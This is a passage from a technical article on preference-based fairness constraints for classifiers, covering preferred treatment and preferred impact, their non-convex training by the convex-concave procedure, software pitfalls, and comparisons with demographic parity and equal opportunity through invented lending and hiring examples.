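Preferred impact then requires the employer to hire from every group at the baseline rate, which amounts to demographic parity. The employer can still improve accuracy by choosing different people within each group, but it cannot change how many it hires from each. If the baseline leaves some vacancies unfilled, the employer may divide those unequally between the groups.

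*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (2023) points out the same obstacle in a problem where two people's shares must add up to 1. No outcome there is better for both than the disagreement point, although bargaining theory usually assumes that one exists. Nash explicitly limited his theory to cases in which both people could gain. Goethals and colleagues derive equality differently. They prove that if the number of favourable decisions is capped, and selecting more members of a group reduces the harm to that group, then minimising the harm to the worst-off group makes the harm equal across groups.

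The result changes under conditional benefit. Suppose 60 people in each group would do the job well, and the baseline hires 45 people from each group, including 30 of those 60. Both groups' conditional benefit is then 50%. A better classifier might hire 50 women, 45 of whom would do the job well, and 40 men, 36 of whom would do it well. Women's conditional benefit rises to 75% and men's to 60%, so both groups are better off by this measure even though men get fewer jobs. Both can gain because 30 of the baseline's 90 places went to people who would not do the job well.

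### Satisfying both conditions

Preferred treatment and preferred impact can each hold without the other. In the earlier example of the bank with unlimited loans and a 35% floor, suppose the cut-off that qualifies 35 people in group A would qualify 65 in group B.

| Policy | A approved | B approved | Preferred treatment | Preferred impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% cut-off for everyone | 20 | 50 | Yes | No |
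| Lower cut-off for A only | 35 | 50 | No | Yes |
| Lower cut-off for everyone | 35 | 65 | Yes | Yes |

With one cut-off for everyone, neither group can envy the other's rule, but group A gets fewer loans than it would under enforced equality. Lowering group A's cut-off brings it up to that level, but group B then envies group A, because group B would get 65 loans under the easier rule instead of 50. Zafar and colleagues hold that preferred treatment protects a system from the charge of "reverse discrimination". Preferred impact alone does not, since the easiest way to help a group is often to relax its rule. In their experiments, each condition sometimes held without the other.

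Both conditions can always hold together. If the baseline is a pooled parity classifier, the bank can use it for every group. No group can then prefer another group's classifier, because they all share one, and each group gets exactly its baseline benefit. The most accurate classifiers that satisfy both conditions are therefore at least as accurate as a pooled baseline.

A baseline that uses different rules for different groups may cause envy, as the baseline with 35 loans for each group does. Approving everybody still satisfies both conditions, but the accuracy guarantee no longer holds. In the table, lowering the cut-off for everyone means lending to 15 people in group B who will probably default, while the baseline refuses 15 who would probably repay. Which policy is more accurate depends on how close those people's chances of repaying are to 50%.

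## How the group classifiers are trained together

Preferred treatment and preferred impact both leave the bank to look for the most accurate classifiers that meet the condition. For preferred treatment with two groups, the exact problem is

$$\min_{\theta_A,\,\theta_B}\; \frac{\text{errors of } \theta_A \text{ on group A} + \text{errors of } \theta_B \text{ on group B}}{N}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad B_A(\theta_A) \ge B_A(\theta_B), \qquad B_B(\theta_B) \ge B_B(\theta_A),$$

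where $N$ is the number of training examples. The error count is not convex, which is why people minimise a surrogate loss instead. The conditions on benefit cause the same trouble. Suppose one set of weights gives two applicants scores of 1 and −3, and another set gives them −3 and 1. Each set approves one applicant. Weights halfway between the two give both applicants −1 and approve nobody. If the rule is that at least one of them must get a loan, two sets of weights obey it and the weights between them do not. Like the error count, benefit also has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

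### Two substitutions

The bank uses a convex surrogate loss, such as logistic loss, for the errors. Zafar and colleagues replace each approval with the positive part of the score, $\max(0, \theta^\top x)$, which they call a ramp function. A refused applicant still adds nothing to the total, but an approved applicant adds their score instead of 1. A group whose members score 6, 2, −1 and −5 has two approvals and a proxy total of 8.

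The plain sum of the scores would be even simpler and would make every constraint linear. But in this group the sum is only 2, because the negative scores of the two people refused cancel most of the positive scores of the two approved. Counting only the positive part of each score prevents this, but someone approved by a wide margin still counts for more than someone approved narrowly. A group can therefore satisfy the constraint on the proxy even when another group's classifier would approve more of its members.

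With logistic loss, the full training problem is

$$\min_{\{\theta_z\}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_z \sum_{(x,y)\in D_z} \log\left(1+e^{-y\,\theta_z^\top x}\right) + \sum_z \lambda_z \lVert\theta_z\rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_z^\top x)\;\ge\;\sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_{z'}^\top x)\quad\text{for all } z\ne z'.$$

Here $D_z$ is the set of training examples in group $z$. The second term of the objective is a regularisation term that penalises large weights, which makes a classifier less likely to fit the quirks of its training data, and $\lambda_z$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each constraint sums over the same people on both sides, so dividing by the size of the group is unnecessary.

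The loss must have a plus sign. The general formula in the 2017 paper has a minus, which would make the optimiser maximise the loss. This is evidently a slip, because Zafar and colleagues print a plus for preferred impact and a minus for preferred treatment in a shortened version of the paper. The shortened version also drops the minus sign from the exponent of the logistic loss, so both signs are worth checking when copying the formulas into code.

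### What links the groups

The objective is a sum of terms that each involve only one group's weights, so without the constraints the bank could train each classifier separately. Preferred treatment prevents this because group A's constraint has $\theta_A$ on the left and $\theta_B$ on the right. The optimiser can satisfy it by raising the scores that $\theta_A$ gives to members of group A, or by lowering the scores that $\theta_B$ gives to the same people. The solution is the mixture that adds least to the total loss. Group B's classifier therefore depends on members of group A, even though the bank will never apply it to them. It depends on their features, which appear in the constraint, and on whether they repaid, which determines how much group A's loss would rise if the optimiser changed $\theta_A$ instead.

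With $k$ groups there are $k(k-1)$ such constraints, and every classifier appears in constraints with every other.

Preferred impact has a simpler structure. The bank trains the parity baseline first, by a separate method, and then computes each group's proxy under it. That gives a fixed number for each group,

$$c_z = \sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,{\theta'_z}^\top x),$$

and the constraint becomes

$$\sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_z^\top x)\ge c_z.$$

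No other group's weights appear in it. Once the regularisation weights are fixed, the problem splits into one small problem per group:

$$\min_{\theta_z}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_z}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,\theta_z^\top x}\right)+\lambda_z\lVert\theta_z\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_z^\top x)\ge c_z.$$

The bank can solve these problems separately and get the same answer as if it had solved them together. The groups still affect each other through the baseline, which depends on everyone's data, but the baseline is fixed before this stage of training begins. Requiring preferred treatment as well links the problems again and raises the number of constraints to $k(k-1)+k=k^2$.

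### Why convex pieces do not give a convex problem

The proxy is a convex function of the weights because it is a sum of terms that are each the larger of zero and a linear function. But the constraint puts a lower bound on the proxy, and the weights that satisfy a lower bound on a convex function do not generally form a convex set.

The two applicants with scores of 1 and −3 show this too. Their proxy is 1 under both sets of weights but 0 halfway between them, so both sets meet a requirement that the proxy be at least 1, but their midpoint does not. An upper limit on the proxy would not cause this problem, because a convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph.

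In preferred treatment, the right-hand side of each constraint acts as a ceiling on the other group's classifier and is harmless. The trouble comes from the left-hand side, the group's proxy under its own classifier. Written as

$$\underbrace{\sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_{z'}^\top x)}_{\text{convex}}\;-\;\underbrace{\sum_{x\in D_z}\max(0,\theta_z^\top x)}_{\text{convex}}\;\le\;0,$$

the constraint is a difference of two convex functions. Problems of this type can be extremely hard in general. Lipp and Boyd (2015), in *Variations and extension of the convex–concave procedure*, show that they include the travelling salesman problem. Methods exist that find the best solution overall, by dividing up the space of possible weights and ruling out regions, but they are often slow. The usual alternative is the convex-concave procedure, a heuristic that keeps the harmless convex function as it is and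 replaces the troublesome one with a straight-line approximation.

### The procedure step by step

Zafar and colleagues use a version of this heuristic from *Disciplined Convex-Concave Programming* (Shen, Diamond and colleagues, 2016). This version extends Lipp and Boyd's penalty method, and Shen and colleagues implemented it in a Python package called DCCP. For the bank, it works as follows.

1. Start from some weights for each group.
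2. Replace the left-hand side of each constraint with its straight-line approximation at the current weights.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem. Each constraint may fall short by an amount $s \ge 0$, called slack, at a cost of $\tau s$ added to the objective.
4. Multiply the penalty $\tau$ by a factor greater than 1, up to some maximum, and return to step 2 with the new weights.
5. Stop when the objective has almost stopped improving, and either the slack has practically vanished or the penalty has reached its maximum.

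The approximation in step 2 has a simple form. Let $P_z$ be the members of group $z$ whom their own classifier currently approves, and let $\hat\theta_z$ be its current weights. For someone in $P_z$, the positive part equals the score, and its slope with respect to the weights is $x$. For someone who is refused, both the value and the slope are zero. The value plus the slope times the change in weights is therefore

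$$\sum_{x\in P_z}\hat\theta_z^\top x+\sum_{x\in P_z}(\theta_z-\hat\theta_z)^\top x=\sum_{x\in P_z}\theta_z^\top x.$$

The old weights cancel, leaving the sum of the new scores of the currently approved members. The list $P_z$ stays fixed while the solver looks for new weights.

This sum never exceeds the true proxy. Someone in $P_z$ contributes $\theta_z^\top x$ to the approximation and $\max(0,\theta_z^\top x)$ to the proxy, which is at least as large. Someone outside $P_z$ contributes nothing to the approximation and zero or more to the proxy. New weights that satisfy the approximate constraint without slack therefore also satisfy the original one. The bound holds for all weights, however far from the current ones, so the training steps don't have to be small.

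If a person's score is exactly zero, the positive part has no single slope. Any slope between 0 and $x$ gives a valid bound, but Lipp and Boyd warn that the choice can affect how well the procedure performs.

The bound is also conservative because it counts score increases only for people already on the list. If the bank approves someone who is currently refused, that approval doesn't count until the next round, when the person joins the list.

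### One round by hand

Take five applicants from group A and four from group B, all invented. The single feature $x$ is the number of times each has changed jobs, measured from the average. In group A frequent changes go with repayment, and in group B they go with default. To keep the arithmetic short, fix the weight on $x$ at 1 for group A and −1 for group B, so that training chooses only the two constants:

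$$\text{A's rule: } x+a \qquad\qquad \text{B's rule: } -x+b.$$

The loss here is hinge loss without regularisation. Hinge loss is zero when every score has the right sign and is at least 1 away from zero. The starting point is $a=0$ and $b=0$, where both rules classify their own groups perfectly and the loss is zero.

| Group | $x$ | Outcome | Score under A's rule, $a=0$ | Score under B's rule, $b=0$ | Score under B's rule, $b=-2$ |
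|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Repaid | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| A | 1 | Repaid | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| A | −1 | Defaulted | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| A | −3 | Defaulted | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| A | −4 | Defaulted | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | −5 | Repaid | −5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | −3 | Repaid | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | Defaulted | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 2 | Defaulted | 2 | −2 | −4 |

At the start, group A gets two loans under its own rule and would get three under B's, so it envies group B. Its proxy is 3 under its own rule and 8 under B's, which violates the training constraint. Group B gets two loans under either rule, and its proxy is 8 under its own rule and 3 under A's.

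Now linearise. A's rule approves the applicants with $x=2$ and $x=1$, so the left side of A's constraint becomes $(2+a)+(1+a)=3+2a$. B's rule approves those with $x=-5$ and $x=-3$, which gives $(5+b)+(3+b)=8+2b$. When neither constant is positive, and leaving out terms that are then zero, the two approximate constraints are

$$3+2a\;\ge\;\max(0,1+b)+\max(0,3+b)+\max(0,4+b),$$

$$8+2b\;\ge\;\max(0,1+a)+\max(0,2+a).$$

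A solution with no loss and no slack is optimal. Group A's loss is zero only at $a=0$. If $a$ rises, the defaulter with $x=-1$ comes too close to the boundary, and if $a$ falls, the borrower with $x=1$ does. Group B's loss is zero for any $b$ from −2 to 0. With $a=0$, the first constraint requires the right side to be at most 3, which happens only when $b$ is −2 or less, so $b=-2$. The second constraint also holds, since it becomes $4\ge 3$.

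Group A would now get two loans under B's rule, the same number as under its own, so it no longer envies group B. The next round would start from the same lists of approved applicants and therefore the same approximate constraints, so the procedure stops.

The constraint on group A has changed group B's rule but not group A's. None of the nine decisions changed, because group B has no training examples between $x=-3$ and $x=1$. But a future applicant from group B with $x=-1$ would be approved under the first version of the rule and refused under the second.

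In the same example, the approximation is a cautious underestimate of the true proxy. At $a=2$, A's rule would give the group's five members scores of 4, 3, 1, −1 and −2, for a true proxy of 8. The approximation gives $3+2\times2=7$ because it leaves out the newly approved applicant, whose score is 1.

### What the procedure guarantees

The original procedure, without slack, has to start from weights that already satisfy the constraints. Lipp and Boyd prove that every later set of weights then satisfies them too, and that the objective never gets worse. The current weights always satisfy the constraints of the next convex problem, so its solution is at least as good.

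The procedure can still stop at a poor solution. Lipp and Boyd give the example of minimising $x^4-x^2$ starting from $x=0$. The straight-line approximation to $x^2$ at that point is zero everywhere, so the procedure minimises $x^4$ and stays at $x=0$. That point is a local maximum, while the true minimum is −0.25, at about $x=±0.71$. For the differentiable case, they cite a proof that the procedure converges to critical points, which include local maxima. *On the Convergence of the Concave-Convex Procedure* examines the same question in detail.

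The penalty version can start from any weights, but it gives up some of this security. While $\tau$ is small, it can break the constraints to reach weights with a lower loss, and Lipp and Boyd consider this worthwhile even when a starting point that satisfies the constraints is known. However, the final weights may not satisfy the constraints. If $\tau$ is large enough, and under some technical conditions, the solver uses slack only when the approximate constraints are impossible to meet, but this can happen even when the original constraints can be met.

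Under preferred impact, the procedure can get stuck if the most accurate classifier for group A refuses all of the group's training members, as can happen when few of them repay. Once the procedure reaches that classifier, $P_A$ is empty, so the left side of A's constraint is zero for any new weights. The shortfall is then the same for every $\theta_A$, so the penalty does not affect the choice. The next round returns the same classifier, even if $\tau$ is raised. A better starting point may not help either, because a low penalty in the first round can let the weights move straight to that classifier.

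According to the *DCCP* instructions, a status of "Converged" means that the slack has gone to zero and the objective has settled, but the solution may not be the best one overall. If slack remains, "Not converged" usually means that some non-convex constraint is unmet. By default, $\tau$ starts at 0.005 and grows by 20% a round, so it first exceeds 1 in round 31. A run that reaches the default limit of 100 rounds ends with $\tau$ at about 345,000, well below its maximum of 100 million.

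Because the answer depends on the starting point, users typically run the procedure from several random starts and keep the best result. *DCCP* can do this but uses a single start by default. Experiments are needed to measure how far the results typically fall short of the best possible. Shen and colleagues tested the package on recovering a noisy signal of 100 values, each 1 or −1, and got error rates very close to those of a much slower solver that finds the best solution. That is encouraging, but fitting fair classifiers is a different problem.

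The bank can improve on a random start by setting $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ to the weights of a trained pooled classifier and running the original procedure from there. Any pooled classifier satisfies preferred treatment, so every round then satisfies the training constraints, and the regularised loss ends no higher than the pooled classifier's. For preferred impact, the bank can start from a linear baseline in the same way. This guarantee applies to the surrogate loss on training data and is weaker than a guarantee about accuracy on new applicants.

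### Software for the method

The original code is public in the *fair-classification* repository and uses DCCP with CVXPY, a Python package for stating optimisation problems. Fairensics, a third-party adaptation of that code, starts from random weights between 0 and 1. It sets the first penalty at 0.5, a hundred times the DCCP default, and warns users when the solver has not satisfied a constraint. It also divides each proxy by the size of the group, which leaves the constraint unchanged but shrinks the slack and so weakens the effect of a given $\tau$.

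Fairensics also contains a serious error. It multiplies the score by zero where it should take the larger of zero and the score, so every proxy for the classifiers being trained is zero. The preferred treatment constraints become $0\ge0$ and restrict nothing. The preferred impact constraints require zero to be at least as large as the baseline's proxy, which is impossible unless the baseline approves nobody. Results from this version are therefore not evidence about either notion.

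*CVXPY 1.9* (2026) offers another route, since it accepts non-convex problems directly and passes them to general solvers such as IPOPT. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (Cederberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules it uses for mixing smooth functions with convex or concave functions that have kinks. These rules limit where the functions with kinks may appear, and they seem to forbid them on the left side of the preference constraint. A solver of this kind would replace $\max(0,\text{score})$ with a new variable that must be at least zero and at least the score. On the left side, it could then meet the constraint by inflating that variable without raising anyone's score.

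A smooth substitute such as $\log(1+e^{\text{score}})$, which is close to the positive part except near zero, avoids the problem. Since the optimization problem no longer has to be a difference of convex functions in a form DCCP accepts, the bank could also use an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and is therefore closer to the count of approvals. The solver would still, in general, find only a local solution.

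### Curved boundaries

Zafar and colleagues note that the same approach works for other classifiers, including support vector machines, which use hinge loss. A kernel version of these can draw curved boundaries. It scores an applicant by their similarity to the people in the training data:

$$f_z(x)=\sum_{i} \alpha_{z,i}\,K(x_i,x)+b_z.$$

The kernel $K$ measures similarity, and training sets the coefficients $\alpha_{z,i}$ and the constant $b_z$. The boundary is curved in $x$, but the score is still linear in these parameters. The score's positive part is therefore convex in them, and the straight-line approximation is again the sum of scores over the members currently approved.

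Preferred treatment changes which training examples each classifier depends on. An ordinary support vector machine for group B uses only examples from group B. Here the constraints also depend on the scores that B's classifier gives to members of group A, so in general the sum that defines B's classifier has to include examples from both groups. With 10,000 training examples and two groups, training involves choosing 20,000 coefficients and computing a table of 100 million similarities. A linear classifier would need one weight per feature for each group.

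### Regularisation weights and tolerances

Besides limiting overfitting, each group's regularisation weight affects both groups' constraints, so changing it can change both classifiers. A larger $\lambda_B$ shrinks the weights in $\theta_B$, which tends to pull its scores towards zero. This lowers group B's proxy under its own classifier, making B's constraint harder to satisfy. It also lowers the scores that $\theta_B$ gives to members of group A, making A's constraint easier to satisfy.

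The bank therefore has to choose the regularisation weights jointly under preferred treatment. With ten candidate values for each group, two groups require 100 training runs and five groups require 100,000. Under preferred impact alone, the bank can tune each group separately, with ten runs per group, as long as it is maximising overall accuracy and keeping each group at or above its own floor.

The regularisation weights chosen for the two groups can differ widely. In the synthetic demonstration that comes with *fair-classification*, the weights for preferred impact are 2.5 for one group and 0.01 for the other. Adding preferred treatment raises the second weight to 0.35.

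The formula divides every loss by $N$, the size of the whole dataset, so a larger group contributes more to the total. If group A makes up a tenth of the data, its average loss has a weight of one tenth, and $\lambda_A$ is ten times as strong relative to that average as it would be if the bank trained on group A alone. Using the same $\lambda$ for every group would regularise the smallest group most heavily. Fairensics leaves the constant term out of the penalty, so even a heavily regularised classifier can still move its boundary to approve more or fewer people.

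Even a solution with no slack satisfies the constraints only for proxies for approvals, and only on the training data. The experiments on real data in the full 2017 paper therefore allow some leeway. A group's benefit must be at least 90% of its target and no more than 0.03 below it. The first requirement is stricter for targets below 0.30, and the second is stricter for targets above that. A group with a target of 0.20 can receive 0.18, and one with a target of 0.60 can receive 0.57. If the second group has 1,000 people, a classifier can pass while approving 30 fewer of them than the definition requires.

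## How the constraints differ from demographic parity and equal opportunity

Demographic parity compares two groups' benefits, while preferred treatment compares one group's benefits under two rules. In the earlier example, a bank lends to women with feature 1 and to men with feature 2. The numbers of women and men with each feature can vary independently, which gives the four counts below. Each row is an invented case with 100 women and 100 men.

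| Women, own rule | Women, men's rule | Men, own rule | Men, women's rule | Demographic parity | Preferred treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | No | Yes |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 | Yes | No |
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 60 | 40 | 20 | No | No |

So a pair of classifiers can satisfy either condition without the other. There is still a link between them. When parity holds, $B_B(\theta_B) = B_A(\theta_A)$, and group B's envy of group A can be rewritten:

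$$B_B(\theta_A)-B_B(\theta_B)\;=\;B_B(\theta_A)-B_A(\theta_A).$$

The right-hand side is the gap that group A's rule would produce if the bank applied it to everyone. So when approval rates are equal, one group envies another exactly when the other group's rule, applied to everyone, would favour the first group. For example, if men and women each get 40 loans and the men's rule would approve 60 women, applying that rule to everyone would give women 20 more loans than men. Women would also gain 20 loans by switching to the men's rule.

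Equal opportunity and the absence of envy can also hold without each other when benefit is measured by the conditional version. Suppose 50 of the women and 40 of the men would repay. If the bank approves 30 of those women and 24 of those men, both conditional benefits are 60% and equal opportunity holds. But women envy men if the men's rule would approve 40 of the 50 women. Now suppose the bank approves 45 of the women who would repay and 24 of the men. Equal opportunity fails, at 90% against 60%, but there is no envy if the men's rule would approve only 40 of the 50 women and the women's rule only 20 of the 40 men.

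For the same pair of rules, whether women envy men can also depend on how benefit is measured. Suppose the women's rule would give loans to 50 women, 30 of whom would repay, and the men's rule would give loans to 45 women, 40 of whom would repay. Women would prefer their own rule if benefit is the share of all women who get loans, but they would envy men if it is the share among women who would repay. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016) recommend using measures that depend on the true label only when the records reliably show which past decisions were right. They doubt that the records do so in hiring and lending, where the labels may reflect biased human judgments.

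### Separate cut-offs on a shared score

One way to reach parity is to keep a single score and give each group its own cut-off, as Hardt and colleagues do after training. For equal opportunity, the bank picks a target share of creditworthy people to approve, finds the cut-off in each group that reaches it, and calculates the cost of the resulting mistakes. It then searches for the target with the lowest cost, which is easy because the cost is a convex function of the target. The bank needs past applicants' scores, groups and outcomes for this, but not their other features.

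Here is an invented example with 100 applicants in each group.

| Score | A: applicants | A: would repay | B: applicants | B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 10 | 9 | 40 | 36 |
| 70 to 79 | 15 | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 60 to 69 | 15 | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| Below 60 | 60 | 10 | 25 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 100 | 64 |

If the bank sets its cut-offs at the edges of these bands, it makes the fewest mistakes by approving everyone who scores at least 60. It can then reach either form of parity by raising the cut-off for group B.

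| Policy | Cut-offs, A and B | Approved, A and B | Approved among those who would repay, A and B | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 60 and 60 | 40 and 75 | 75% and 94% | 39 |
| Equal opportunity | 60 and 70 | 40 and 55 | 75% and 75% | 43 |
| Demographic parity | 60 and 80 | 40 and 40 | 75% and 56% | 52 |

Under the demographic parity policy, group B gets 40 loans but would get 75 with group A's cut-off. Under the equal opportunity policy, the bank approves 75% of the creditworthy people in group B but would approve 94% of them with group A's cut-off. Group B envies group A in both cases.

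The conflict is the same as in the earlier case where women needed ten more points than men. The following derivation, which is original, makes it exact. Let $s(x)$ be the shared score, and let $t_A < t_B$ be the two cut-offs. Everyone who passes the higher cut-off also passes the lower one, so

$$B_B(\theta_A)-B_B(\theta_B)\;=\;\text{share of group B with } t_A\le s(x)<t_B.$$

Group B, which has the stricter cut-off, envies group A if any of B's members fall between the two cut-offs. For conditional benefit, only members who would repay count. Group A never envies group B, since switching to B's cut-off could only reduce the number of loans it gets.

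If nobody in group B lies between the cut-offs, the bank could apply $t_A$ to both groups without changing any decisions. Different cut-offs can therefore achieve demographic parity without envy only where one shared cut-off would also achieve it. The same is true of equal opportunity if nobody creditworthy in group B lies between the cut-offs.

The derivation depends on both groups sharing a score. If the groups' rules weigh the features differently, each group may prefer its own rule, as in the example of men and women whose labels depend on different features. Hardt and colleagues also let the score use group membership. Switching rules would then change a person's score as well as the cut-off, and could leave them worse off.

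It also assumes fixed cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues' stricter condition, equalised odds, requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay and the same approval rate among people who would default. Meeting it usually takes two cut-offs per group, with a lottery for people who score between them. One group's rule can then be more lenient than the other's at some scores and harsher at others, so whether either group envies the other depends on where its members' scores lie.

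### The cost on real credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested the cut-offs on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, divided into Asian, white, Hispanic and black borrowers. Their hypothetical lender profits from lending to anyone with less than an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account. They report each policy's profit as a share of the maximum.

| Policy | Cut-offs | Profit |
|---|---|---|
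| Maximum profit | One per group | 100% |
| Race-blind | One for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per group | 69.8% |

As derived above, when two groups have different cut-offs, the group with the higher one envies the other if any of its members fall between the two, which is almost certain with this many borrowers. Even the profit-maximising policy then fails preferred treatment, because it sets a different cut-off for each group. Among policies with fixed cut-offs, only the race-blind one passes. Preferred treatment would therefore cost this lender 0.7% of its maximum profit, compared with 7.2% for equal opportunity and 30.2% for demographic parity.

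Preferred treatment costs the lender little here because it changes little. Under the race-blind cut-off, black borrowers who would not default found it much harder to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity requires these groups to qualify at the same rate, which takes a higher cut-off for white and Asian borrowers, who would then prefer the cut-off for black borrowers. Hardt and colleagues call the fairness guarantee of race-blind lending "quite weak", since a lender has little reason to improve poor predictions about a small group. Preferred treatment gives no stronger guarantee when the groups share a score and the cut-offs are fixed.

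### Two situations that parity cannot separate

Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity and equal opportunity "oblivious", meaning that anyone can check them from each person's group, outcome and the decision they received, without seeing the features or the rule. Preferred treatment is not oblivious, because checking it requires applying one group's rule to the other group's features.

Hardt and colleagues construct two lending situations in which decisions, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution, so no oblivious test can distinguish them. In one, the lender looks at financial activity, which differs between the groups only because their repayment rates differ. A single cut-off on activity satisfies equalised odds. In the other, the lender looks at wealth, which determines the chance of repaying and is higher on average in one group. The lender has to set a higher cut-off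 for the wealthier group to satisfy equalised odds.

Preferred treatment does distinguish the two cases. Neither group would prefer the other's rule when one cut-off on activity applies to everyone, but the wealthier group would prefer the other group's lower cut-off on wealth. A lender that has both features for the same people can exploit this. If wealth equals activity plus a number that depends only on the group, the lender can express identical decisions as one rule about activity, which passes, or as two rules about wealth, which fail. As with the stand-in for sex, the result depends on how the lender writes the rule.

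### The training constraints

Before the preference paper, the same researchers had built training methods for both forms of parity. For demographic parity, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, start from a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, under which one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of another's. Approval rates are counts, with the usual problems for an optimiser, so they limit a covariance instead. Let $z_i$ be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and let $\bar z$ be group B's share of the data. The constraint is

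$$-c\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i\;\le\;c.$$

Splitting the sum by group gives a simpler form, where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the group sizes:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)\,\theta^\top x_i\;=\;\frac{N_A N_B}{N^2}\,\bigl(\text{mean score in B}-\text{mean score in A}\bigr).$$

The constraint therefore limits the gap between the groups' average scores. With groups of equal size and average scores of 2 and 1.2, the covariance is $0.25\times0.8=0.2$. The covariance is linear in the weights, so the weights that satisfy the constraint form a convex set, and with a convex loss an ordinary solver can find the global optimum. A smaller $c$ brings the average scores closer, which usually brings the approval rates closer too, though equal averages do not guarantee equal rates.

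The 2015 paper also gives a reversed version of the problem, in which the bank first finds the lowest possible loss, then minimises the size of the covariance while letting the loss rise by no more than a chosen percentage. Zafar and colleagues intend this for the "business necessity" provision in US discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparity but should keep it as small as its performance needs allow.

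For equal opportunity, the 2016 paper keeps the covariance but replaces the score with a function that is non-zero only for creditworthy people whom the bank refuses:

$$g(x,y)=\begin{cases}\min(0,\;\theta^\top x) & \text{if } y=+1,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } y=-1.\end{cases}$$

A creditworthy person with a score of −3 contributes −3, and one with a score of 2 contributes 0. The constraint keeps the covariance between $z$ and $g$ within $c$ of zero. For a linear score, $g$ is concave. The covariance subtracts one group's total from the other's, so it is a difference of concave functions and the constraint is not convex in general. Zafar and colleagues solve the resulting training problem with the convex-concave procedure, which they later used for preference-based constraints.

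The formula averages over everyone in a group when it should average over the creditworthy members, and this causes an error when the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A would repay and 30 of 100 in group B. The bank refuses 20 of the 60 and 10 of the 30, all with scores of −1. Equal opportunity holds exactly, since the bank approves two thirds of the creditworthy people in each group. But the totals of $g$ are −20 and −10, so the covariance is not zero. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2019) gives a later version that takes the covariance over a subset of people that depends on the fairness notion, which makes a correction possible.

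### Where the curvature comes from

The demographic parity constraint is convex because it uses plain scores, including negative ones. Plain scores would make the preferred treatment constraint linear too. Parity constraints can also be non-convex. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) write demographic parity with both a linear stand-in and a convex-concave one, and note that restricting either to people with positive labels gives equal opportunity. So whether training is a convex problem depends mostly on the function that replaces the count of positive predictions, and only a little on whether the condition concerns parity or preference.

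*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) keeps parity constraints convex by using two stand-ins, one convex and one concave. The same method would work for preferred treatment. Each decision counts as 1 if the person is approved and 0 otherwise. Under a group's own rule, this count would be replaced with $\min(1,\text{score})$, which is concave and never larger than the count. Under the other group's rule, it would be replaced with $\max(0,1+\text{score})$, which is convex and never smaller than the count. Requiring the concave total to be at least the convex total gives a convex constraint, and any classifiers that satisfy it are free of envy on the training data.

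For any given score, the concave function is smaller than the convex one. A pooled classifier gives each person the same score on both sides of the constraint, so it always violates the constraint, even though it satisfies preferred treatment by definition. The bank could no longer fall back on a pooled classifier, so it would lose the guarantee of doing at least as well as the best pooled classifier.

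### Models, membership and accuracy

The methods also differ in ways that matter to a bank choosing between them. The last column describes the best classifiers that satisfy the exact condition. Training with proxies for that condition may not find them.

| Method | Models | Group membership used in decisions | Training constraint | Link between groups' rules | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
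| Demographic parity by covariance | One | No | Linear, so convex | One shared rule | At most the best pooled classifier's |
| Equal opportunity by covariance | One | Optional | Not convex | One shared rule | Without membership, at most the best pooled classifier's |
| Hardt and colleagues' cut-offs | One score, one cut-off per group | Yes | None; cut-offs set after training | Cut-offs must give equal rates | With the best possible score, the highest that equal opportunity allows |
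| Preferred treatment | One per group | Yes | Not convex | Each rule constrains the others | At least the best pooled classifier's |
| Preferred impact | One per group | Yes | Not convex | Only through the fixed baseline | At least the baseline's |

The accuracy entry for the cut-offs comes from a proof by Hardt and colleagues. If the score is the true probability of repaying given a person's features and group, no rule that satisfies equal opportunity has a lower expected loss than the best pair of cut-offs on that score. The proof extends to any oblivious condition, although some conditions require randomized decisions. It does not cover preferred treatment, because that condition depends on the features.

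Zafar and colleagues present preference-based fairness as allowing more accuracy than parity. For preferred treatment, the guarantee behind this claim covers only parity classifiers that apply one rule to both groups. Parity classifiers with group-specific rules can be more accurate than preferred treatment allows. Suppose a bank uses a perfectly accurate rule for each group, approving 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the men's rule would approve 60 of the women. These rules satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity. They fail the unconditional form of preferred treatment because more women would be approved under the men's rule, so the bank may have to give up some accuracy to satisfy it.

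In the experiments, the preference-based classifiers are allowed to use group membership in their decisions, but the parity classifier is not. Lipton and colleagues show that withholding membership worsens the trade-off between accuracy and parity. In the 2016 paper's tests on synthetic data, the equal-error method lost about 5% in accuracy when it could not use membership, with mostly similar levels of fairness. Some of any advantage the preference-based classifiers have over pooled parity may therefore come from treating groups separately, which a parity classifier could also do.

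### Envy over outcomes

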